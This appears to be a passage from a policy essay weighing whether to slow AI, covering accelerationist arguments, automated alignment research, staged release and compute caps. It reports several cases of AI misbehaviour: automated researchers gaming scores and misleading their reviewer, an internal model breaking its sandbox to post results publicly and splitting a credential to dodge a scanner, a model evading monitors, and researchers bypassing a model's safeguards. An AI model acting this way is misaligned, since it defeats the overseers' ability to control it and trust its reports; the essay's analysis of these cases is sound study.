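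The systems with a safe record may also have been too weak to cause a final failure. People have used chatbots for years without losing control of them, which is good evidence about chatbots but much weaker evidence about systems that could run a company's computers without supervision.

Waiting can still help if people can learn about the danger without running the dangerous system. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a new system would cause an irreversible failure, and that a year of research has an even chance of revealing the fault if there is one. Waiting a year means losing that year's benefits, but it lowers the risk by half a percentage point. This is worthwhile if the loss from a failure would be more than about 200 times a year's benefits. It is easy to believe that human extinction would be a loss that large. If the research would reveal nothing, waiting only delays the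 same risk.

How much such research can reveal depends on the systems available for study. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach people much about the alignment of more capable ones. If that is generally true, people learn most from systems nearly capable of causing a final failure. Nobody knows exactly where that point is, so people might start waiting too early to learn much, or so late that waiting is no longer possible.

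A final failure is a serious problem for the process view, because nobody could do anything after detecting it. One reply is that institutions can learn from smaller failures. People survived the attack on Hugging Face and could study it, and correcting its causes may prevent something worse. But this works only if the worse failure has the same causes and gives some warning. A system that behaves well until it can take control would leave no smaller failures to learn from.

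Someone who holds the process view therefore needs at least one standard that a system meets before people run it, which is that they will still be able to correct it after it fails. This is a property of the system in its setting, and somebody has to establish it beforehand, much as the property view requires for alignment as a whole. It is a more modest requirement than alignment, because officials may still be able to switch off an assistant that misjudges many claims. However, the limits on proof that Großmann describes apply to this property too, and a later upgrade could remove it, so people would have to check it again each time the system changed.

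If nobody can show that a system meets the standard, the process view gives a reason to hold that system back, even if institutions correct ordinary faults quickly. It does not give a reason to hold back AI in general. The agency's officials, for example, can switch their assistant off, so delaying it would not help prevent a final failure.

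## Accelerationist positions that rely on adaptation

The process view does not settle whether to slow AI down if people can still correct an AI system after it fails. Many opponents of slowing agree that AI will cause problems nobody foresees, but they trust people to deal with each problem as it appears. Some base this trust on markets, others on the growth of knowledge, the slow spread of new technology, or inventions that protect people from its dangers. These reasons count against different premises of the argument for slowing, so evidence against one reason may not weaken the others.

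### Markets and selection

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that markets correct errors better than any plan could. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he calls the market economy "an exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system". Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that the people closest to a transaction know things that no central planner can gather. Markets can correct errors quickly because buyers avoid a disappointing product, and the seller then either improves it or leaves the market.

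Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that makes the same case in terms from physics and biology. One of its founders, who writes as Beff Jezos, describes companies and states as organisms that compete for resources. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* cites Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. By this reasoning, regulation slows adaptation because it makes companies more alike. Jezos also argues that regulators rely on simple models of an economy too complex to predict, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy affects everyone below. Jezos therefore recommends "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript on diyhpl.us of a discussion about the movement's origins, a speaker rejects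 giving control of the economy to "a few hall monitors".

Andreessen and Beff deny that slowing AI would narrow the gap between change and correction (premise 5). If society learns by letting companies experiment, fewer experiments mean slower learning. Gans argues similarly for faster adoption, but he says the answer depends on how likely harm is and whether people can undo adoption. Andreessen also denies that the harm avoided would outweigh the benefits lost to delay (premise 6). He believes any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

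Someone who holds the process view can accept part of this. Markets are good at correcting products that don't suit their buyers, but the assistant's buyer is the benefits agency, not the claimants. The agency might be content with an assistant that refuses too many claims, because refusals save money. Wrongly refused claimants can't go to another agency, so the supplier doesn't learn about these errors from the market. It has to learn about them from appeals, courts and auditors instead. Andreessen is hostile to some of this work. He lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a long campaign against technology, but many companies use those names for efforts to find harm to people who are not their customers.

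Fisher's theorem doesn't justify relying on adaptation. Selection among companies favours whatever helps a company survive and grow, which benefits the public only if companies that treat people badly tend to fail. Selection can also be too slow, since even a varied population dies out if its environment changes faster than the critical rate.

### Progress as the source of solutions

Andreessen also lists problems that technology has solved, such as starvation with the Green Revolution and pandemics with vaccines. The physicist David Deutsch, whom Andreessen names among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, gives a philosophical basis for this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that problems are inevitable but soluble, because all evils come from a lack of knowledge. Since nobody can foresee the next problem, he thinks the best preparation is a society that creates knowledge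 quickly and corrects its errors. On this reasoning, slowing AI would also slow the discovery of ways to correct it. Deutsch's followers can therefore deny both that correction is hard to speed up (premise 4) and that slowing would help (premise 5).

Much of this is close to the process view, which also treats correcting errors as work that never ends. But Deutsch's principle implies nothing about how quickly problems get solved. A problem is soluble if some knowledge would solve it, even if people find that knowledge too late. A better auditing method discovered in June doesn't help a claimant who lost her home in March. Andreessen's list of solved problems has the same weakness. People starved for thousands of years before the Green Revolution, and the list leaves out societies that failed to solve their problems.

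The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an answer to the precautionary principle, which favours holding a technology back when its harms are uncertain. More wants people to weigh the losses from a restriction as carefully as the risks of the technology, and he puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction. His principle challenges the claim that the harm avoided by slowing AI outweighs the losses from delay. It doesn't rule out slowing AI, because someone could meet that burden with measurements showing that correction had fallen behind.

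Someone who holds the process view can accept More's principle for harms that people can repair. For harms that people cannot repair, the burden of proof favours whichever side benefits from a lack of evidence. At the agency, an audit shows what a model got wrong only after six months, and under More's rule the agency would keep using the model until then.

### Slow diffusion

Accelerationists can use an argument from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who are not accelerationists themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects on the economy will take decades to unfold, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. They therefore deny that AI, as people use it, changes faster than institutions can correct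 it (premise 3). If the agency needs years to reorganise its work around the assistant, its auditors also have those years to find and correct problems.

The history of computers supports these positions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that large investments in information technology between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work and trained people. The paper also reports on a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools but needed ten months to reach the target. The announcement had little effect. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in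 code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The company had allowed itself twelve months and finished in ten. That is also less than the sixteen months by which the European Union postponed even the earlier of its high-risk duties. During the study, the share of the company's changes that it labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent. Software developers are early adopters of AI. In a survey that He and colleagues cite, over 70 per cent of them used it daily in 2026. A benefits agency with old computer systems and legal duties would probably take longer, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

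Supporters of the process view can accept slow diffusion as a reason not to slow adoption, as long as someone keeps measuring the speed of diffusion. It is a much weaker reason not to slow capability growth or internal deployment, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research long before most offices have adopted the old one, and a single powerful system might do serious damage with very few users.

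### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that people should choose what to accelerate. He favours speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He criticises accelerationists who leave out defence, because he thinks a world where attack is easier faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then taking permanent control.

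He illustrates the alternative with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Buildings already filter their air, so the outbreak ends after about 60 per cent of people follow simple advice on masks and staying at home. People can respond quickly because they built the testers and filters before the pandemic.

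Buterin rejects premise 4 only for societies that prepare, which he thinks can speed correction up enough. The objection he found most persuasive came from AI safety researchers, who told him that such preparation might take half a century while highly capable AI might be three years away. He responded by proposing two measures to slow dangerous development. He would begin with legal liability for harm, which could fall on users, on companies that offer or develop AI, and on the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over. Liability would give those owners a reason to secure their computers.

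If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical period, to give people time to build defences. Large AI machines would contain a chip that stopped them unless three international bodies approved their operation every week. Until warning signs appeared, developers could carry on almost as before. Buterin calls both measures temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

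Buterin's later public statements became more specific and then more favourable to slowing. In February 2026, ForkLog (2026) quoted his reply to a developer who had described an AI agent that could earn money and copy itself. He objected that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world, which is close to the concern behind the process view. In March, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2026) reported that he opposed a halt to data centres and preferred the ability to cut computing power in an emergency. By July, according to Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, he proposed triggers for a temporary halt, such as a pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment from automation, or signs that people were losing control of AI.

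In November Buterin went further, saying that slower growth in computing power "seems quite net good" (quoted in Frances, 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*). He expects better algorithms to let today's data centres do within four years what larger ones could do in two, so the delay would be short. He thinks the world needs that time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological risks. Because research depends on many things besides AI, he expects a one-year delay in AI to delay research by much less than a year.

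Someone who holds the process view can accept all of this. Buterin's position also shows that someone can want technology in general to speed up and still want the computing power behind AI to grow more slowly. Its weak point is the assumption that people can speed up protective technology without also speeding up the dangerous kind. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that the plan works only if builders keep choosing protective technology, generation after generation, when incentives may push them elsewhere. Many tools also serve both defence and attack. Software that finds security flaws helps engineers repair them and criminals exploit them, so funding defence can also speed up attack.

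### What would change their minds

Buterin names events that would lead him to support a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the speed of diffusion, which people can measure, so rapid adoption in hospitals or courts would be evidence against it. More's principle allows for evidence that a restriction does more good than harm. All of them can therefore agree with advocates of slowing AI on a test of whether adaptation is keeping up.

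Andreessen says he believes in testing ideas empirically, but his manifesto doesn't describe any evidence that would make him favour slowing AI. He does have a standard for judging AI, since he writes that the combination of technology and markets "works for us", which would be false if AI made most people worse off. But he has no way of finding out whether that has happened.

Beff is harder to classify. Beff writes that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that capture more energy, and has no particular allegiance to biological life. On this view, if AI outcompeted and replaced people, the process would have worked. A reader of Beff's notes answers with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because her death would return useful nutrients to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that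 gives her no reason to want to die, and a process tending towards an outcome likewise doesn't make the outcome good.

On one of two readings of Beff, survival is what makes an AI system aligned. No surviving system could then be misaligned, so the word "aligned" would not distinguish one surviving system from another. Nobody could detect a misfit, because a misfit is a difference between what a system does and some standard it should meet. This reading differs from the process view in kind, not just in degree. On the constitutive claim, alignment consists in a practice of correction, but that practice compares AI with what people need and can be done badly even when the system survives.

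On the other reading, survival is evidence of something else that Beff values, such as intelligence or consciousness. Beff predicts that intelligent systems without consciousness will lose out to conscious ones. In the discussion under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one contributor reports that Beff does not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The same contributor thinks the real dispute is over whether markets have an "inherently aligning" effect. On this reading, Beff has a view of alignment, though not of alignment with human beings. That view depends on the prediction that conscious systems will win out, which could be wrong. Companies might buy unconscious systems because they are cheaper, and Beff gives no reason to expect buyers to care whether a system is conscious.

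### AI that repairs AI

Most people who trust adaptation now expect AI itself to speed up correction. The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study with close ties to Anthropic. It covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Five copies of an AI researcher built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score.

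The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance that a method closed across three to five tests. Chen and colleagues gave a method zero if it failed to improve results on even one test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the AI researchers had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

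Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The AI systems overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and they cost about $4 an hour, while the people were paid $150 an hour. The comparison favors the AI, because people submitted each idea once and never saw how it performed, whereas the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

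In a further experiment, a weaker model corrected a stronger one, which matters more for whether correction can keep up with capability. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If weaker models can keep doing this for their successors, the capacity to correct AI will grow with each generation. But the gap between these two models was small, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet had been told to fix.

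The experiments sped up only part of the correction loop. People had already noticed the ten failures, judged them wrong and built tests for them. Suppose the agency's audits take six months and its supplier then takes a month to repair the assistant. A fault that makes the assistant wrongly refuse 200 people a month would affect 1,400 people before the repair. An instant repair would reduce that only to 1,200.

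Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their AI researchers cannot work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a test. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Half an hour of training is enough to study flattery, but some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much longer. That would be a serious problem for anyone who expects k to grow as fast as g.

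AI systems used to correct problems also need correcting themselves. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI doing the research resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But the reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the AI researchers it was checking, so it might miss the same things they do.

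*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that blind spots shared by people and AI systems could defeat automated alignment research even if no AI system sabotages it. Much of the work consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. If people and AI systems overlook the same errors, developers will believe they have aligned a model when they haven't, and unsolved problems will accumulate even as the recorded number falls.

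### What happened to the reviewers

A study by He and colleagues provides evidence from ordinary work, using 196,212 code changes made by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. There, as at most companies, a colleague normally reviews a change before it becomes part of the product, so review is a correction loop for software. The number of changes per active developer slightly more than doubled. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues' output in the same months as a benchmark. They estimate that AI accounts for a rise of about 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant.

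| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, partly because more people were writing code, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Together these figures imply that for every 100 changes at the start, 11 went through without human review. By the end there were 310 changes, about 99 of them without human review. People reviewed roughly 211 changes instead of 89, mostly by approving them without comment.

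An accelerationist can call this a success. The company didn't have to slow its developers to the pace of its reviewers, and the signs of trouble that He and colleagues could measure did not get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. If the purpose of review is to catch defects, software seems to have taken over much of it without an obvious loss.

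But the measures are coarse. He and his colleagues could not observe customer-facing incidents or identify code that works today but will be hard to maintain in three years. They consider the company an unusually favourable case. Code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the software among the people responsible for it. Silent approval does little to spread that knowledge, and people who no longer understand a system are poorly placed to judge the AI that reviews it.

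*On Autopilot?* (2026) examines open-source projects and reports that most AI-assisted changes were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. So AI can increase both the number of changes and the work of correcting each one, and busy reviewers may respond by skipping that work.

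These studies support the claim that AI speeds up correction when people have already agreed what counts as an error and a computer can test for it, but accelerationists need a broader claim. Where human judgement was part of the process, the company sped up largely by using less of it per change.

### Courts, elections and deliberation

The main objection to relying on adaptation is that courts, elections and public deliberation take time because people have to hear each other, think and decide. An AI system could issue a verdict in a second, but it would be replacing the judge. If alignment depends on the judgement of the people AI affects, replacing them with faster software removes the judgement that was supposed to correct AI.

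On 3 November 2026, according to Frances, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 28 of which would limit building if passed. Software might have predicted the results weeks earlier, but even an accurate prediction would not have given anybody the authority to stop a data centre, because that authority comes from the vote. The votes also pose a problem for accelerationists who want society to adapt by itself, since voters are part of society and restricting data centres is one way they can adapt. Such votes can also produce the variation that Beff wants, because some places may restrict building while others allow it.

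The best reply is that judgement takes up only a small part of the delay. If a claimant waits six months for a one-hour hearing, most of the wait comes from queues, missing papers and scheduling. AI can shorten all of these and leave the hearing to a person.

Buterin describes a scheme for deciding which open-source projects to fund that applies a small amount of human judgement to many questions. Jurors answer a small random sample of the questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Each juror has only a few questions, and so has time to think about them. Anyone may enter an AI model that predicts the answers to all the questions, and the scheme combines the models to match the jurors' answers as closely as possible. The agency could similarly have a panel of officials and claimants study 200 disputed files. Software that matched the panel's decisions could then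 search thousands of other files for likely mistakes and send those back to an official.

This reply weakens the claim that correction has a fixed speed, and someone who holds the process view should welcome it, because people still set the standard. It works less well for rare faults. If a fault affects one file in a thousand, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18 per cent chance of including an example. The software also extends judgements the panel has already made, so a new kind of dispute has to go back to the panel.

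The time this gains depends on how many disputes are new in that sense. Suppose officials can give 100 disputes a month proper attention, and software correctly settles nine out of ten without them, so the agency can handle 1,000 a month. If disputes double every four months, they grow from 100 to 1,000 a month in a little over thirteen months. After that, the agency keeps up only if the share that needs fresh judgement also halves every four months. An accelerationist who relies on this reply is therefore assuming that AI's future faults will mostly resemble ones people have already judged.

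## Staged release: limiting use without limiting capability

In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and admits more only if the evidence from earlier users is good enough. The reasoning is that a new kind of fault does less harm if few people are using the system when it appears.

### Who gets access, and what nobody can take back

A developer's own staff usually get a model first. OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. During research, models run in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what the models can reach. During internal deployment, employees use them for practical work, and during external deployment, people outside the company use them too. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

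External deployment often happens in stages too. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer the model's most advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

At each step the developer measures what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 per cent. Another test, run without the usual safeguards, tempted the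 models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

In a staged release, the developer widens access if results are good and can end it at once if they are bad, as long as the model runs on computers the developer controls. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run it, removes that option. People with a copy can keep using the model and strip out its safeguards, as they could with Stable Diffusion. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends limits on open-sourcing the most powerful models. It also recommends that developers keep the ability to change or stop a deployment when evidence of serious problems emerges.

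### From GPT-2 to Astra

The practice goes back to 2019, when OpenAI at first published only a small version of GPT-2, a text generator. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, but it published the full model that November. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI now calls the delay "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, replies that GPT-2's gradual release already followed the approach OpenAI now recommends. OpenAI could slow the release but not reverse it, because it was publishing the model's weights.

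In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi contrasts this specific danger with the general precaution over GPT-2. According to the model's system card, a detailed safety report, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use an early version widely. Internal use began on 24 February, and in April a small number of partners got the model for defensive security work. Anthropic's scaling policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require restricting access this way, so the policy also did not determine when to end the restriction.

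Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the launch partners, along with over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By early June the programme had about 200 partners, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic also said it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

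On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It launched with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Vetted partners got the same model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted. A developer can therefore limit access based on what people ask as well as who they are.

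Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that, a day after public use began, Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on the model because AI researchers and developers had accused it of "secret sabotage". On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off all users. It then trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

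That correction loop took 19 days to complete, but it may not have corrected much. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could identify the same flaws, and the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. The episode also doesn't prove that exposing the weakness required a public release, because Amazon was already one of Anthropic's partners.

Astra reached the public faster. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model with a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access two days later, and that paying users and developers were due to follow within days. On 7 October, less than five weeks after Astra's first release, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 was rolling out globally in ChatGPT. With stages this short, a company can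 catch faults that appear within days, but not harms that take months to notice.

### Three stages at the benefits agency

Staged release suits the view of alignment as an ongoing process because it lets developers keep learning about a system while limiting how many people a fault can hurt. How much they learn depends on the stage.

Suppose the benefits agency tests a new model that wrongly refuses one claim in fifty. It starts by giving the assistant 500 old files that auditors have checked, and nobody acts on the recommendations. The assistant should get about ten wrong, which is enough for a rough estimate of its error rate. A rarer fault that affects one file in a thousand, such as a misreading of foster carers' allowances, has only a 39 per cent chance of appearing in the 500 files. The agency also can't learn from old files what officials will do with the assistant's advice.

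Next, one office uses the assistant for 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 monthly claims. The assistant wrongly refuses about 20 people a month, instead of the 200 it would refuse if it handled every claim. Over six months the rare fault will almost certainly affect somebody. The agency can also see whether officials check the recommendations or just approve them, and it starts to receive appeals. But an office in an inland city may have no claimants who earn their living from seasonal fishing, in which case the agency learns nothing about how the assistant treats them.

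Finally, every office uses the assistant. The agency might discover only now that advisers across the country have learned which phrases get a claim approved, or that AI-written appeals have overloaded the tribunals. Officials' gradual loss of skill could go undetected in all of these trials if it takes five years to notice.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* distinguishes evidence about a model's responses from evidence about its interactions with people and about its deployment in a particular workplace. Testing the model on the old files provides evidence only about its responses. Using it in the office provides the other two kinds, but mainly about that office.

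The slow audits also cause a problem for the trial. The findings on six months of claims are complete only after a year, and by then the supplier has produced five newer models. Even if the office kept the original model throughout, the agency must then choose between installing an outdated assistant everywhere and restarting the trial.

Passing each stage can also reassure people too much. Guest and colleagues warn of a false sense of security, and of a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain from deploying it but not safe enough for society to benefit. They suggest that a regulator should be able to block such deployments. The agency could also gain from a system that isn't safe enough for society to benefit, since wrongful refusals save it money, so it shouldn't be the only one evaluating its trial.

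### What grows out of sight

Slowing public release does not by itself slow a developer's internal work. The public first got access to a model of Mythos Preview's class fifteen weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every three or four months, as METR and the UK AI Security Institute have estimated, a fifteen-week lead amounts to about one doubling. At that rate, a one-year lead would give the developer's staff models that could complete tasks at least eight times as long as the public's best models could.

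A constant delay doesn't make AI change faster for the public. If every model reaches the agency a year late, a new one still arrives every two months. The jumps between models get larger if releases become rarer, or if a developer withholds several models and then releases its best one because a rival has done the same. The agency would face such a jump if it spent a year testing one model and then installed the newest. Faults that might have appeared one at a time could then appear together and be too many for its auditors to handle.

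Developers' own use of AI is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. At list prices, the median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day, up 62 per cent from September. In late November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed claims by OpenAI and Anthropic employees that their companies' next models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, that they were harder to control in tests, and that some might never reach the public.

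Outsiders learn about such models mostly from what companies or their employees choose to reveal. Sometimes they see a result, as when the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with help from a research version of Claude. These glimpses don't show whether the gap is widening, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap properly.

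Restricted access also weakens the search for faults. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards and studies how malicious users behave. Because Mythos Preview had a limited release, Anthropic planned to do both with generally available models instead.

However, outsiders can examine internal models without a public release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such specialists can look for deception or a weak sandbox, but they are unlikely to notice that an assistant misreads foster carers' allowances, a mistake a foster carer would spot at once.

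### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successive models and learning from each. OpenAI made an early case for it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), arguing that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition would give people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and make rules, and would let society and AI "co-evolve" while the stakes are relatively low. OpenAI hoped that releasing weaker versions first would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*). TechTalks' *OpenAI's AGI strategy* (2023) interprets the "tight feedback loop" that OpenAI wanted as a readiness to find that every assumption about the technology was wrong. Much of this reasoning fits the view that alignment is an ongoing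 process.

The argument for iterative deployment is strongest when mistakes do little harm. By 2026 they could do serious harm, and OpenAI was looking for feedback before the public had access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) still defends iterative deployment, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. But its evidence comes from a model that OpenAI was using only internally and that could work alone for very long periods.

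OpenAI had told this model to post some results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then followed a benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another case, it split an access credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers, and the existing tests had missed the new behaviour.

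OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer, added a monitor that tracks whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the missed ones to be minor.

This is good evidence that a correction loop can work before a public release, and it weakens the claim that holding models back stops people from learning. It also shows that internal use can affect outsiders. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants in the benchmark, including a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.7, had already seen the technique and built on it. Almost the whole loop ran inside one company, which found, judged and repaired the faults, and decided when to tell the public.

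The attack on Hugging Face happened even earlier in a model's life, during an evaluation, so restricting outside users could not have prevented it. OpenAI's November statement accordingly covers training as well as release. It requires the company's ability to understand, align and secure its models to "stay ahead" of their capabilities, which is close to a rate condition. OpenAI also accepts that its new safety requirements slow releases, and says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet them.

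### Competition and dependence

Early release can speed up the change that institutions are trying to keep up with. Sales help pay for the next model, and a popular product gives rivals a reason to hurry. Rivals can also train their own models on the product's answers. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and Fable 5 has classifiers to detect them. Guest and colleagues add that more useful AI systems can accelerate work on their successors. Anyone who wants faster release but slower capability growth therefore needs something other than release policy to slow that growth.

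Users also come to depend on the tools they have. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, and researchers at an AI company probably value these tools more than most people do. Still, if the agency's officials felt similarly, their managers would find it hard to switch the assistant off on an auditor's advice.

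Fable 5's suspension began three days after its launch, when few customers could have reorganised their work around it. Withdrawing it after a year would have been much harder, so the suspension doesn't show that developers can easily withdraw a model people depend on.

### When to release faster

The process view favours faster release with slower capability growth when ordinary use is the best way to find faults, people can repair the harm, and the developer can still withdraw the system. The agency's assistant fits these conditions if the agency keeps enough officials who can decide claims by hand. Nobody can learn how the assistant treats claimants while it is held back, and slower upgrades give auditors time to use what they find. The case is stronger if outsiders can't inspect the developer's internal models, because public use may then be their only way to learn about them.

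Treating alignment as an ongoing process favours slower release, even while capability keeps growing, when a few users could do irreversible damage and stronger models help to prevent it. Mythos Preview fits this description. Anthropic reports that the model found thousands of unknown flaws in critical software, and restricting access gave defenders time to repair them before attackers had a similar tool. Releasing it to millions of people would have greatly increased the danger without helping much with the repairs. Publishing its weights would have been worse, because nobody could have recalled them.

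Slower release is not enough once a model is dangerous inside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. If monitoring gets worse as models get stronger, developers may miss faults while a model is still internal and has no outside users to restrict. Someone who holds the process view then has a reason to slow internal deployment or capability growth, whatever happens to public release.

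## Compute caps and conditional pauses

Compute caps and conditional pauses can slow the work inside an AI company, which release policy can't do. They require someone to check that developers comply and a rule for when the restriction ends.

### A cap with numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out one of the most detailed proposals in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposal would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations that computer chips perform. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission.

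The limit is below the amount of computation used to train some existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could legally train either of them again. People could keep using existing models.

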